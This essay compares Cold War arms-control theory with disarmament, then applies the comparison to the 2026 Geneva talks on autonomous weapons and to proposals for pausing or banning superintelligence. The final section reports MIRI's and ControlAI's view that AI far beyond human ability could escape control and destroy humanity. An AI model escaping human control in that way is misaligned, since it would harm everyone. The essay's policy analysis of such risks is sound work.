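# Arms control versus disarmament, and the choice between pausing and regulating AI

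## How strategists separated arms control from disarmament in 1960 and 1961

Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons, usually with the aim of leaving few or none. Arms control is restraint by rival states in the number, type, deployment or use of their weapons, meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It need not reduce weapons and can sometimes involve adding them. Until the late 1950s, "disarmament" was the general word for both. A small group of strategists separated the two ideas in 1960 and 1961, as the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their first intercontinental missiles. The most influential were Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, his co-author Morton Halperin, and Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught international relations at the London School of Economics.

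General disarmament was then the declared aim of East-West talks, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed it unanimously in November 1959. Negotiations had produced nothing, mainly, as Larsen recounts in *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002), because the Soviet Union objected to the verification, or checks on compliance, that the West thought essential. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, describes disarmament and military policy in that period as "quite separate, if not antithetical". People who worked on disarmament expected it either to follow better relations between the superpowers or, more often, to bring them about.

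Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) begins by observing that governments had started to discuss safeguards against surprise attack as a form of disarmament. These safeguards protected each side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they could hardly be a step towards eliminating those weapons. Schelling proposed to judge each measure separately, by whether it made war less likely. That test left open whether a government should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or new arrangements for the arms both sides already had. He noted that officials still assumed disarmament could only save money, although the new approach might cost more.

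### What each term covers

In *The Control of the Arms Race*, published in 1961 by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Bull defined disarmament as the reduction or abolition of armaments. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Krepon 2012, *Hedley Bull*), which can apply to the number or type of weapons states hold, or to how they deploy and use them. Bull recognized that the two overlap. A treaty under which rivals give up chemical weapons is both, because it eliminates weapons through joint restraint. An understanding about where bombers may patrol is arms control but not disarmament. A government that scrapped its arsenal regardless of what its rivals did would be disarming without any shared restraint.

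Schelling and Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in the same year. They gave arms control three aims: "the avoidance of a war that neither side wants", a cheaper and less risky arms competition, and less violence if war came anyway. They wrote that "the essential feature of arms control is the recognition of the common interest", by which they meant a common military interest. Jervis stresses how odd this sounded. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over something, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that enemies had strong reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people would expect the sharpest conflict. Their argument implied that arms control and national strategy had much the same goals, and that a general could favour both.

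Arms control did not require the two sides to trust each other. Schelling wrote that even if each expected the worst of the other, both had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, avoiding war by false alarm, keeping third parties from dragging them into war, and saving money on weapons that cancelled each other out. He thought open distrust might even help, because a pretence of good faith clouds people's reasoning. Ancient despots who hated each other, for example, exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass to guard against treachery.

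### Crisis stability

The central idea in this work was crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains much by striking first, so fear of an attack does not itself cause one. Schelling called the danger "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states in a crisis each value continued peace at 0, a war they start at −30, and a war their enemy starts at −100. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting is worth −100 × *p*, while striking is worth −30 whatever the enemy intended. A state therefore does better to strike once it puts the chance of attack above 30%. Both governments prefer peace to war, but a faulty radar warning that raises one government's estimate from 10% to 35% is enough to start a war. The other government can do the same calculation, so it has reason to fear such an error and raise its own estimate.

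Now let both states make their forces hard to destroy, by putting missiles in submarines or moving them about on railways. An attacker can no longer disarm its victim and must expect heavy retaliation, so striking first costs −55. The victim keeps most of its force and can fight or bargain with it, so suffering the first blow costs −60. The general rule is:

threshold = (peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − being struck)

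With the new figures, the result is 55 ÷ 60, or about 92%. The radar scare passes, though neither state has given up any weapons. Each state is now less effective at attacking, which Schelling thought was a worthwhile trade if the enemy also became less effective.

Arms control had some uncomfortable implications, such as favouring weapons that could destroy cities but could not hit the enemy's missiles, because these deterred without tempting anyone to use them first. Hoffmann explains in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986) that Bull considered the balance stable only if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike and neither could shield its own people and industry. He therefore opposed missile defences. According to Robert Ayson's chapter in Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), Bull also accepted that stability might require large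 and advanced arsenals, and he credited Schelling with this point.

The approach was also much harder to apply than a rule that fewer weapons are better. Schelling admitted that experts would disagree about any measure and that their analysis would go out of date quickly. A satellite that warns of an attack one year may guide an attacker's missiles the next. The more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more likely it is to favour one side.

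### Why zero can be unstable

The same reasoning also weighed against the disarmers' goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states may each hold 1,000 warheads and one hides 20 extra. It has 2% more than its rival but can do almost nothing new with them, because the rival can still retaliate with 1,000. If both states have promised to hold none, the same 20 warheads give the cheater a monopoly, and it can threaten cities without fear of nuclear retaliation. Inspectors could therefore safely miss 20 hidden warheads under the 1,000-warhead limit but not under a total ban.

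Schelling suggested that arms races might become "more violent, the lower the level of armament" at which they began. He thought Americans had stayed fairly calm about Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, because existing arsenals were so large that no single achievement could upset the balance. States that felt "nearly naked" would be much more alarmed by a rival's scientific surprise. Abolishing weapons would also not erase the knowledge of how to build them, so two disarmed states that quarreled could race to rearm.

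Many disarmers answered that a world authority would keep order. Schelling asked whether it would escape the old problems: an enemy might take it by surprise, its threats of massive punishment might not be believed, and it might lack the resolve to act. He returned to the subject in an article on deterrence under total disarmament. *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), a review of Bull's book in *World Politics*, referred readers to that article.

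The argument applies only to the final cuts before zero, so it gives no reason to prefer 10,000 warheads to 1,000. By Hoffmann's account, Bull thought the superpowers held far more than they needed, though he agreed that very low numbers would reward cheating or a first strike. The argument also assumes that a cheating state can hide weapons. If inspectors could find 20 warheads as reliably as 1,000, the argument would rest only on the danger of a race to rebuild.

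### The nuclear test moratorium

Schelling's best example of arms control was a moratorium on nuclear testing that was in effect as he wrote. A moratorium is a temporary halt that each side usually keeps only while the other does. Late in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had signed no treaty to create the moratorium, and no inspectors checked it. Schelling thought they had probably kept it anyway, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Each side gave up improvements to its weapons while its rival did the same, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. Because the prospect of the other side resuming is the main sanction behind any arms agreement, signed or unsigned, he counted the moratorium as a "genuine instance" of arms control.

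Schelling argued that rivals who reach a limit without discussing it need one that both can recognise, such as a border or an all-or-nothing rule. A complete halt to nuclear testing would therefore last better than a selective one in which each side chose its own permitted yields and altitudes. He also complained that hardly anyone had asked whether more tests would help engineers build safer, better protected forces or help an attacker learn how to destroy missiles in their silos. By his own criterion this was the question that mattered, and he did not think the answer obvious. Verification had also become harder during the talks, when scientists worked out "decoupling", a way to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Schelling expected surprises of this kind with every agreement.

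The moratorium lasted less than three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of atmospheric tests, including the largest explosion ever set off. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The sanction worked as Schelling had described, since one side's return to testing led the other to resume, but the prospect had not deterred the Soviet government, which gained a lead of several months. Strategists use the term "breakout" for such a move, in which a party goes from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond.

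In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The line between permitted and banned tests is clear enough to satisfy Schelling's rule, and each party could monitor the banned environments without sending inspectors into another's territory.

Bull was never as enthusiastic as Schelling about unspoken agreements. Ayson notes that in 1967 Bull granted that they existed and mattered a great deal, but complained that Schelling had offered only speculation as evidence. The moratorium is better evidence than most, but it ended almost without notice, which is a reason for caution about such agreements.

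### The disarmers' case

Larsen reports that many disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. According to the reference work *American Foreign Relations*, disarmers dismissed arms control as an illusion and kept supporting general and complete disarmament. The new field was less uniform than its critics supposed. *Arms Control*, the 1960 special issue of *Daedalus* that carried Schelling's essay, also printed the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament.

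Britain's most prominent advocate of disarmament was Philip Noel-Baker, a Quaker and former Labour minister who published *The Arms Race* in 1958 and won the Nobel Peace Prize a year later. He had hired Bull in 1956 to help with his research, and Krepon lists him as a member of the study group that the Institute convened for Bull's book. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace and the Arms Race* (1959), Noel-Baker recalled the night of 4 August 1914, when he heard Big Ben strike midnight as the horse artillery passed on its way to France. In a passage that Quakers in the World reproduces, he wrote that the freedom and secrecy governments had always claimed in preparing for war "have failed to bring us security from war". He wanted the United Nations to control all nuclear weapons. The superpowers would have to dare to trust each other's willingness to disarm, according to the Nobel Prize's *Philip Noel-Baker*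 page, whereas Schelling thought they could do without that trust.

The case for disarmament is most persuasive over a long span of time, because deterrence has to hold in every crisis for as long as the weapons exist. Jerome Wiesner, the engineer who introduced the *Daedalus* issue, noted that wars had come regularly, each major one larger than the last, and he saw every reason to expect another if governments carried on as they were. Each superpower, he wrote, was "running an arms race with itself", because its rival soon matched every advance and both ended up less secure. A disarmer could accept everything Schelling said about submarines and silos and still object that he was only lowering a yearly risk of war that nobody should run indefinitely.

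Bull had already replied in a long 1959 review of *The Arms Race*, which Robert O'Neill summarises in Bell and Thatcher's collection. He argued that political tensions cause wars and the accumulation of arms does not. He had gone through the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences for Noel-Baker and found that the major states were far apart and moved further apart as tensions rose. Most governments and voters believed they needed weapons to defend their liberty, so they would not give them up. A world authority strong enough to make them disarm might well be oppressive. In his book, he likewise argued that arms races arise from political conflicts, "are kept alive by them, and subside with them".

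In his reply, Schelling conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms. But he argued that if institutions were wise enough to abolish weapons and permanently prevent arms races, they might also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them. He suggested that it was a double standard to call disarmament practical and such restraint impossible.

Bull's argument is the stronger of the two, but it also weakens the case for arms control, which he supported. If politics drives arms races, it also decides whether arms control can work. Bull accepted this, saying that no system of arms control would start or last unless certain political conditions held. He also thought that some kinds and deployments of weapons made a decision for war more likely than others did, which is part of what Noel-Baker was saying.

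Alva Myrdal, who ran Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, later raised a different complaint, having seen the negotiations from the side of countries without nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* treats her paper *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967) as an early critique of a world divided into nuclear haves and have-nots. By 1976 she had turned the criticism into a book, *The Game of Disarmament*, and in its subtitle she accused the United States and Russia of running the arms race. According to a Kirkus review from the time, she charged that the Americans had sabotaged several real openings for disarmament. In her view, arms control legitimized the arms race by letting the two strongest powers agree on rules and keep competing.

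Later events give her some support. The superpowers' first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. According to Hoffmann, Bull himself came to acknowledge that negotiations had generated new increases in armaments. Bull also blamed the superpowers' conduct for encouraging other states to seek nuclear weapons, but he did not conclude that general disarmament had become more feasible.

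### The hawks' objection and Jervis's assessment

Hawks attacked arms control from the opposite direction. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can get arms control only when they least need it. Rivals close to war trust each other too little to agree on anything important, while states on good terms can agree because they no longer fear each other's weapons. Jervis, who is not a hawk, offers evidence for this. Obstacles that had looked immovable under Brezhnev vanished once Gorbachev began to liberalise the Soviet Union, and Jervis credits that change more than the negotiators' ingenuity.

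Gray's rule has exceptions. The test ban treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow within weeks of mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Gray could answer that such agreements required the parties to give up little. The strategist Bernard Brodie partly agreed in a 1976 essay, which the Stimson Center has summarised. He thought that war between the superpowers was very unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds, but that it could save money. His prime example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which spared both sides the expense of a system that did not work well.

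Gray also doubted that crisis stability was desirable. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by escalating to nuclear war. That promise might not be credible if neither superpower could gain by striking first, and in 1980 he wrote that his country could not accept "the crisis stability that precludes first use of strategic nuclear weapons". Jervis answers that a threat can deter without being a deliberate plan, since any fighting may get out of control. During the Cuban crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident persuaded Kennedy that the confrontation had to end. Jervis admits that his answer also implies a limit to arms control, because governments would provoke more crises if crises became truly safe.

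Jervis concludes that the theory of 1960 was right about one danger but gave it too much attention. He finds it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off at once if they could have returned to where they stood before. States mostly fight over territory, dominance and ideology. He also points out that the usual calculation omits how each side values peace. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one state sees peace as slow defeat and values it at −50 instead of 0. These figures are invented, but they show the effect of the omission. With vulnerable forces, the state attacks even when it is certain that no attack is coming, because it values attacking at −30 and peace at −50. Protected forces still help, but the state now attacks once it puts the chance of being attacked at 50%, while a contented state with the same weapons would wait until 92%. Jervis adds that the early theorists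 did not ask whether American policy was needlessly making the Soviet Union less secure, probably because they shared the general belief that Moscow wanted to expand more than it feared attack.

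## Autonomous weapons: ban them or regulate their use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention is a framework for protocols that each restrict or ban one kind of weapon. Campaigners want bans, either in a new protocol or in a separate treaty. The United States and Russia would rather rely on the existing law of war and voluntary guidelines. The dispute resembles the old one between disarmers and arms controllers, but the campaigners take the 1997 landmine ban as their model and rarely mention the strategists of 1961.

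### The humanitarian case for a ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). The following year, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons.

The most familiar argument for a ban concerns civilians. The law of war obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military gain. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the scene, but a machine might detect two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

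Human Rights Watch also argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that if an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the victims might have nobody to hold responsible. A court can convict the weapon's commander only if the commander intended the killing, or knew or should have known of the danger and failed to act. The programmer probably didn't intend a crime, and legal immunities protect armed forces and their contractors from many civil suits.

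The argument from human dignity applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Campaigners hold that a person should not die because software matched them to a target profile, since a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation".

Supporters of this tradition, which they call humanitarian disarmament, judge a weapon by what it does to people. Their main achievements are the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Survivors played a large part in both campaigns. A working paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes their participation as a reminder of the "humanitarian imperative" behind that ban.

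Schelling's test, whether a measure makes war less likely, can give the opposite answer. A minefield on a border slows an invader but cannot be used to invade, so it may well be stabilising. The United States made much the same argument about Korea when it declined to join the 1997 treaty. Humanitarian treaties also do not depend on a rival's restraint. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, but the members gave up their weapons anyway, hoping that stigma would influence countries that had not joined.

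That independence from rivals has limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. This fits Bull's view that governments keep the weapons they believe they need.

### The case for regulating use

Governments that oppose a ban usually argue from existing law. The rules protecting civilians apply to every weapon, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are legal. The United States went further in a working paper of 4 November 2026, described in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). American officials wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. They preferred a non-binding text because governments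 could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves and don't feel panic or a desire for revenge. Both this and the campaigners' claim that machines will misjudge civilians are predictions, and which one proves right probably depends on the setting. A drone looking for fighters in a crowded street has far more civilians to confuse with its target than an interceptor that shoots down missiles over open sea.

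Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, and Megan Lamberth offer a more general test in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They ask why some limits on weapons have lasted and others have collapsed. States find a limit desirable when they think a weapon's military value is small compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it is. A limit is feasible when states can agree on exactly what it forbids, they can comply and check that others do, and only a manageable number of countries need to take part.

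A general ban on autonomous weapons scores poorly on most of these points. Armed forces value these weapons for their speed and their ability to keep working when an enemy jams radio links. Many countries can build them, and an engineer can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software change that an inspector cannot see from outside.

Clarity is the exception, because it can favour a ban over graded rules. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote of poison gas that "no gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre suggested that banning only autonomous weapons that target people might be more practical than banning all autonomous weapons. Armies have less need for weapons that target people than for machines that attack other machines.

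### A stability argument for limits

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a different case for limits, arguing that autonomy would undermine crisis stability, an idea from the Cold War.

Their main example is a confrontation between two swarms of armed drones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes five seconds to travel from one swarm to the other, and a human operator takes ten seconds to review the video and decide how to respond. A side that waits for its operator loses its swarm, so both sides let the drones return fire automatically. If one drone then misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a launch, it could start a battle that neither government ordered. Neither side can test the encounter in advance, because neither will share its software with the other.

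Altmann and Sauer also worried that swarms could help find and attack nuclear forces. If swarms could locate submarines or mobile launchers, those forces would lose the protection that made striking first unattractive in the earlier example of two states in a crisis.

No two autonomous swarms have yet fought such a battle, so the evidence comes from analogies. Scharre points to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. But navies have used automatic defences against missiles since the 1980s without setting off a war. The closest military warning comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

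The stability argument and the humanitarian argument apply to different weapons. A swarm that attacks only uncrewed boats threatens no civilians, but it could start a war between great powers. Campaigners first want to ban cheap drones that target people in civil wars, although these drones barely affect the strategic balance.

### Why the landmine model fits badly

*How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), by Elvira Rosert and Sauer, compared the campaign with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. A landmine is an object that anyone can recognise, its military value was modest, and campaigners could show governments thousands of people whom mines had maimed. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that designers can add to almost any weapon. Major armed forces expect a great deal from it, and its victims were mostly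 hypothetical.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for a preventive prohibition, which bans a technology before it exists or is widely deployed. The CCW's parties adopted the ban as a protocol in 1995, before any army had used the lasers, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. But a blinding laser is a single device with a narrow purpose, which armies could give up without losing much.

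In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer had already advised campaigners to emphasize dignity over the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. Better sensors and software could weaken that claim, and a campaign built on it might end up endorsing the improved weapon. Their point about the lack of victims has become outdated sooner. Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that these weapons "are already in use", although *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, notes that armies have not yet deployed them widely.

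Sauer's *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2020) proposes a treaty obliging states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, because diplomats cannot list autonomous weapons as they would list missiles. How much control is required, and when, would vary. A ship's crew might switch on its missile defences and let them run, while an attack near civilians would need a person to approve the target. In practice, the treaty would regulate how armed forces use a broad range of weapons, most of which they could keep, though advocates may still call it a ban because it forbids attacks without human control.

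### The two-tier approach

Many governments now favour a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended this in 2021, and France, Germany and several other European states proposed a version a year later. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. It would limit the others by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require human supervision. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for much the same prohibitions before the 2026 conference, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Stop Killer Robots also supports both bans and rules.

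The approach combines disarmament with regulation, so the label matters less than where negotiators draw the line between the tiers. In a 2022 working paper, for example, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, needs no human at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can expand its own capabilities through learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain them.

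### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, the GGE on LAWS (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes its subject as a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

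Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition still put agreement in doubt on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's work. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus that day, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. According to 日本時事新聞, the agreed elements would have armed forces keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They also rule out shifting responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objected that the group had restated general principles and agreed on no specific bans. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text.

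The next question was what the group should do with its elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Their proposal named no particular prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

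| Mandate | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Estimates of support differ because they count different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the governments that accepted the expert group's elements as a basis for negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. The campaign counts 130 worldwide. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations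 on "an instrument", a term that does not commit them to binding law. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports match his account of the outcome. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, after objections, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate".

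On Friday afternoon a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty retreated to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally to one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning they proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second was gone.

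According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) requires the expert group to write an instrument by consensus without prejudging its legal nature, and to recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The ABC News report also describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 with no commitment to binding rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that its legal force is still undecided.

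The new mandate goes beyond that of 2023, because the group will now draft the instrument itself. But the mandate's verb is little guarantee of progress, since the CCW's parties had already told the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, still welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

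### What Russia, the United States and China wanted

Russia resisted hardest. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report. Both countries nonetheless oppose legally binding rules, as does Israel, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times.

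China's position is harder to establish. It abstained in October, but Bot Mutiny lists it among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. Because Russia and America openly opposed a protocol, China never had to show whether it would accept one. The reports also conflict on France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) places both in a group of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, while the later summary describes them as resisting a binding law.

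This record is little help in deciding whether a ban or regulation is the better strategy. Russia refused to negotiate before anyone had settled what a protocol would forbid, and the consensus rule let it block binding regulation as well as a ban. A narrow ban on weapons that target people might have done better or worse than a broad set of rules, but the conference never tested the two separately. The record does weaken the argument that regulation is the realistic choice because the major military powers will accept it. So far those powers have accepted general principles with no legal force, and nobody knows whether the principles will change how they fight.

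### The Shenzhen statement

While the delegates argued in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not describe a written text, a definition or a way to verify compliance, and the AsiaOne report quotes no Chinese official.

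If the account is right, the agreement is closer to Schelling's idea of arms control than anything the Geneva conference discussed. Two rivals recognised a common military interest without trusting each other or giving up a weapon, and Bessent said their competition over AI would not affect it. Xi and Joe Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

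The word "major" excludes most of what concerns the campaigners. If a general orders an offensive and releases a thousand drones that choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, so the agreement would not prevent this. It would do little more to restrain the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe, which could begin shooting before any leader had decided on an operation.

### A treaty outside the CCW

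Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did this after they were disappointed with the CCW, and both campaigns won treaties that no single state could veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munition ban, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, could start the process.

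Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. 日本時事新聞 raises this problem for Japan, which would be bound by limits that Russia, North Korea and perhaps China had not accepted. Humanitarian campaigners can answer that each member still reduces the danger to civilians, and that stigma may restrain states outside the treaty. But this does not address the risk of accidental war between great powers, because the swarms most likely to start one would belong to states that had not joined.

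## Advanced AI: the case for halting it and the case for managing the race

The Geneva talks concern what armed forces may do with AI. A separate dispute is about whether companies should keep advancing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some people want development to stop, either temporarily or before it reaches a certain point. Others expect it to continue and want to make the competition less dangerous through agreements between rivals or domestic law. Both camps often draw on the history of nuclear treaties but seldom cite Schelling or Bull.

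### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, companies would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signers wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

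The institute organized a second appeal in October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The signers wanted a ban on developing it that governments would lift only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The new demand was narrower than the old one, since companies could keep improving AI up to some point, but it had no expiry date. It also had broader political support, with signers including Susan Rice, national security adviser under Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

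Neither text explained how a halt would work, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that does. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of those researchers, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so he should brake now. Scher also argued that, unlike a nuclear arsenal, superintelligence would give its owner no advantage, because if it escaped control, it would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else.

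The draft has 16 articles and would restrict three things:

- **Training.** The treaty would ban the largest training runs, measured by the amount of computation, and inspectors would monitor medium-sized ones. The version that MIRI published in November 2025 set the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.
- **Chips.** Countries would move their specialized AI chips into monitored facilities and let inspectors track new ones from the factory. In the August 2025 draft, the rule applied to anyone with the equivalent of eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Eight of them cost $200,000 to $300,000, so the rule would not affect people who play computer games.
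- **Research.** Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a cap on computation alone would not stop progress. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable. Scher called the verification of this ban one of the plan's weak points.

A new international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would conduct the inspections. Any member that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request a special inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. Penalties could range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure, and Scher raised the question of using them against countries that never joined. Doing so would be a large departure from the arms control of the 1960s, in which states bound only themselves.

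*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes a shorter and more political case. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for such a treaty, argues that no technical method in sight would let people stay in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. He adds that even if one company found a method, nothing would stop a less careful company or country from going ahead. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter others from developing it. He also thinks the opportunity to enforce a ban is temporary. Advanced AI now depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres that satellites can see, but within a few years better algorithms and hardware could let developers build superintelligence with resources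 too small to monitor.

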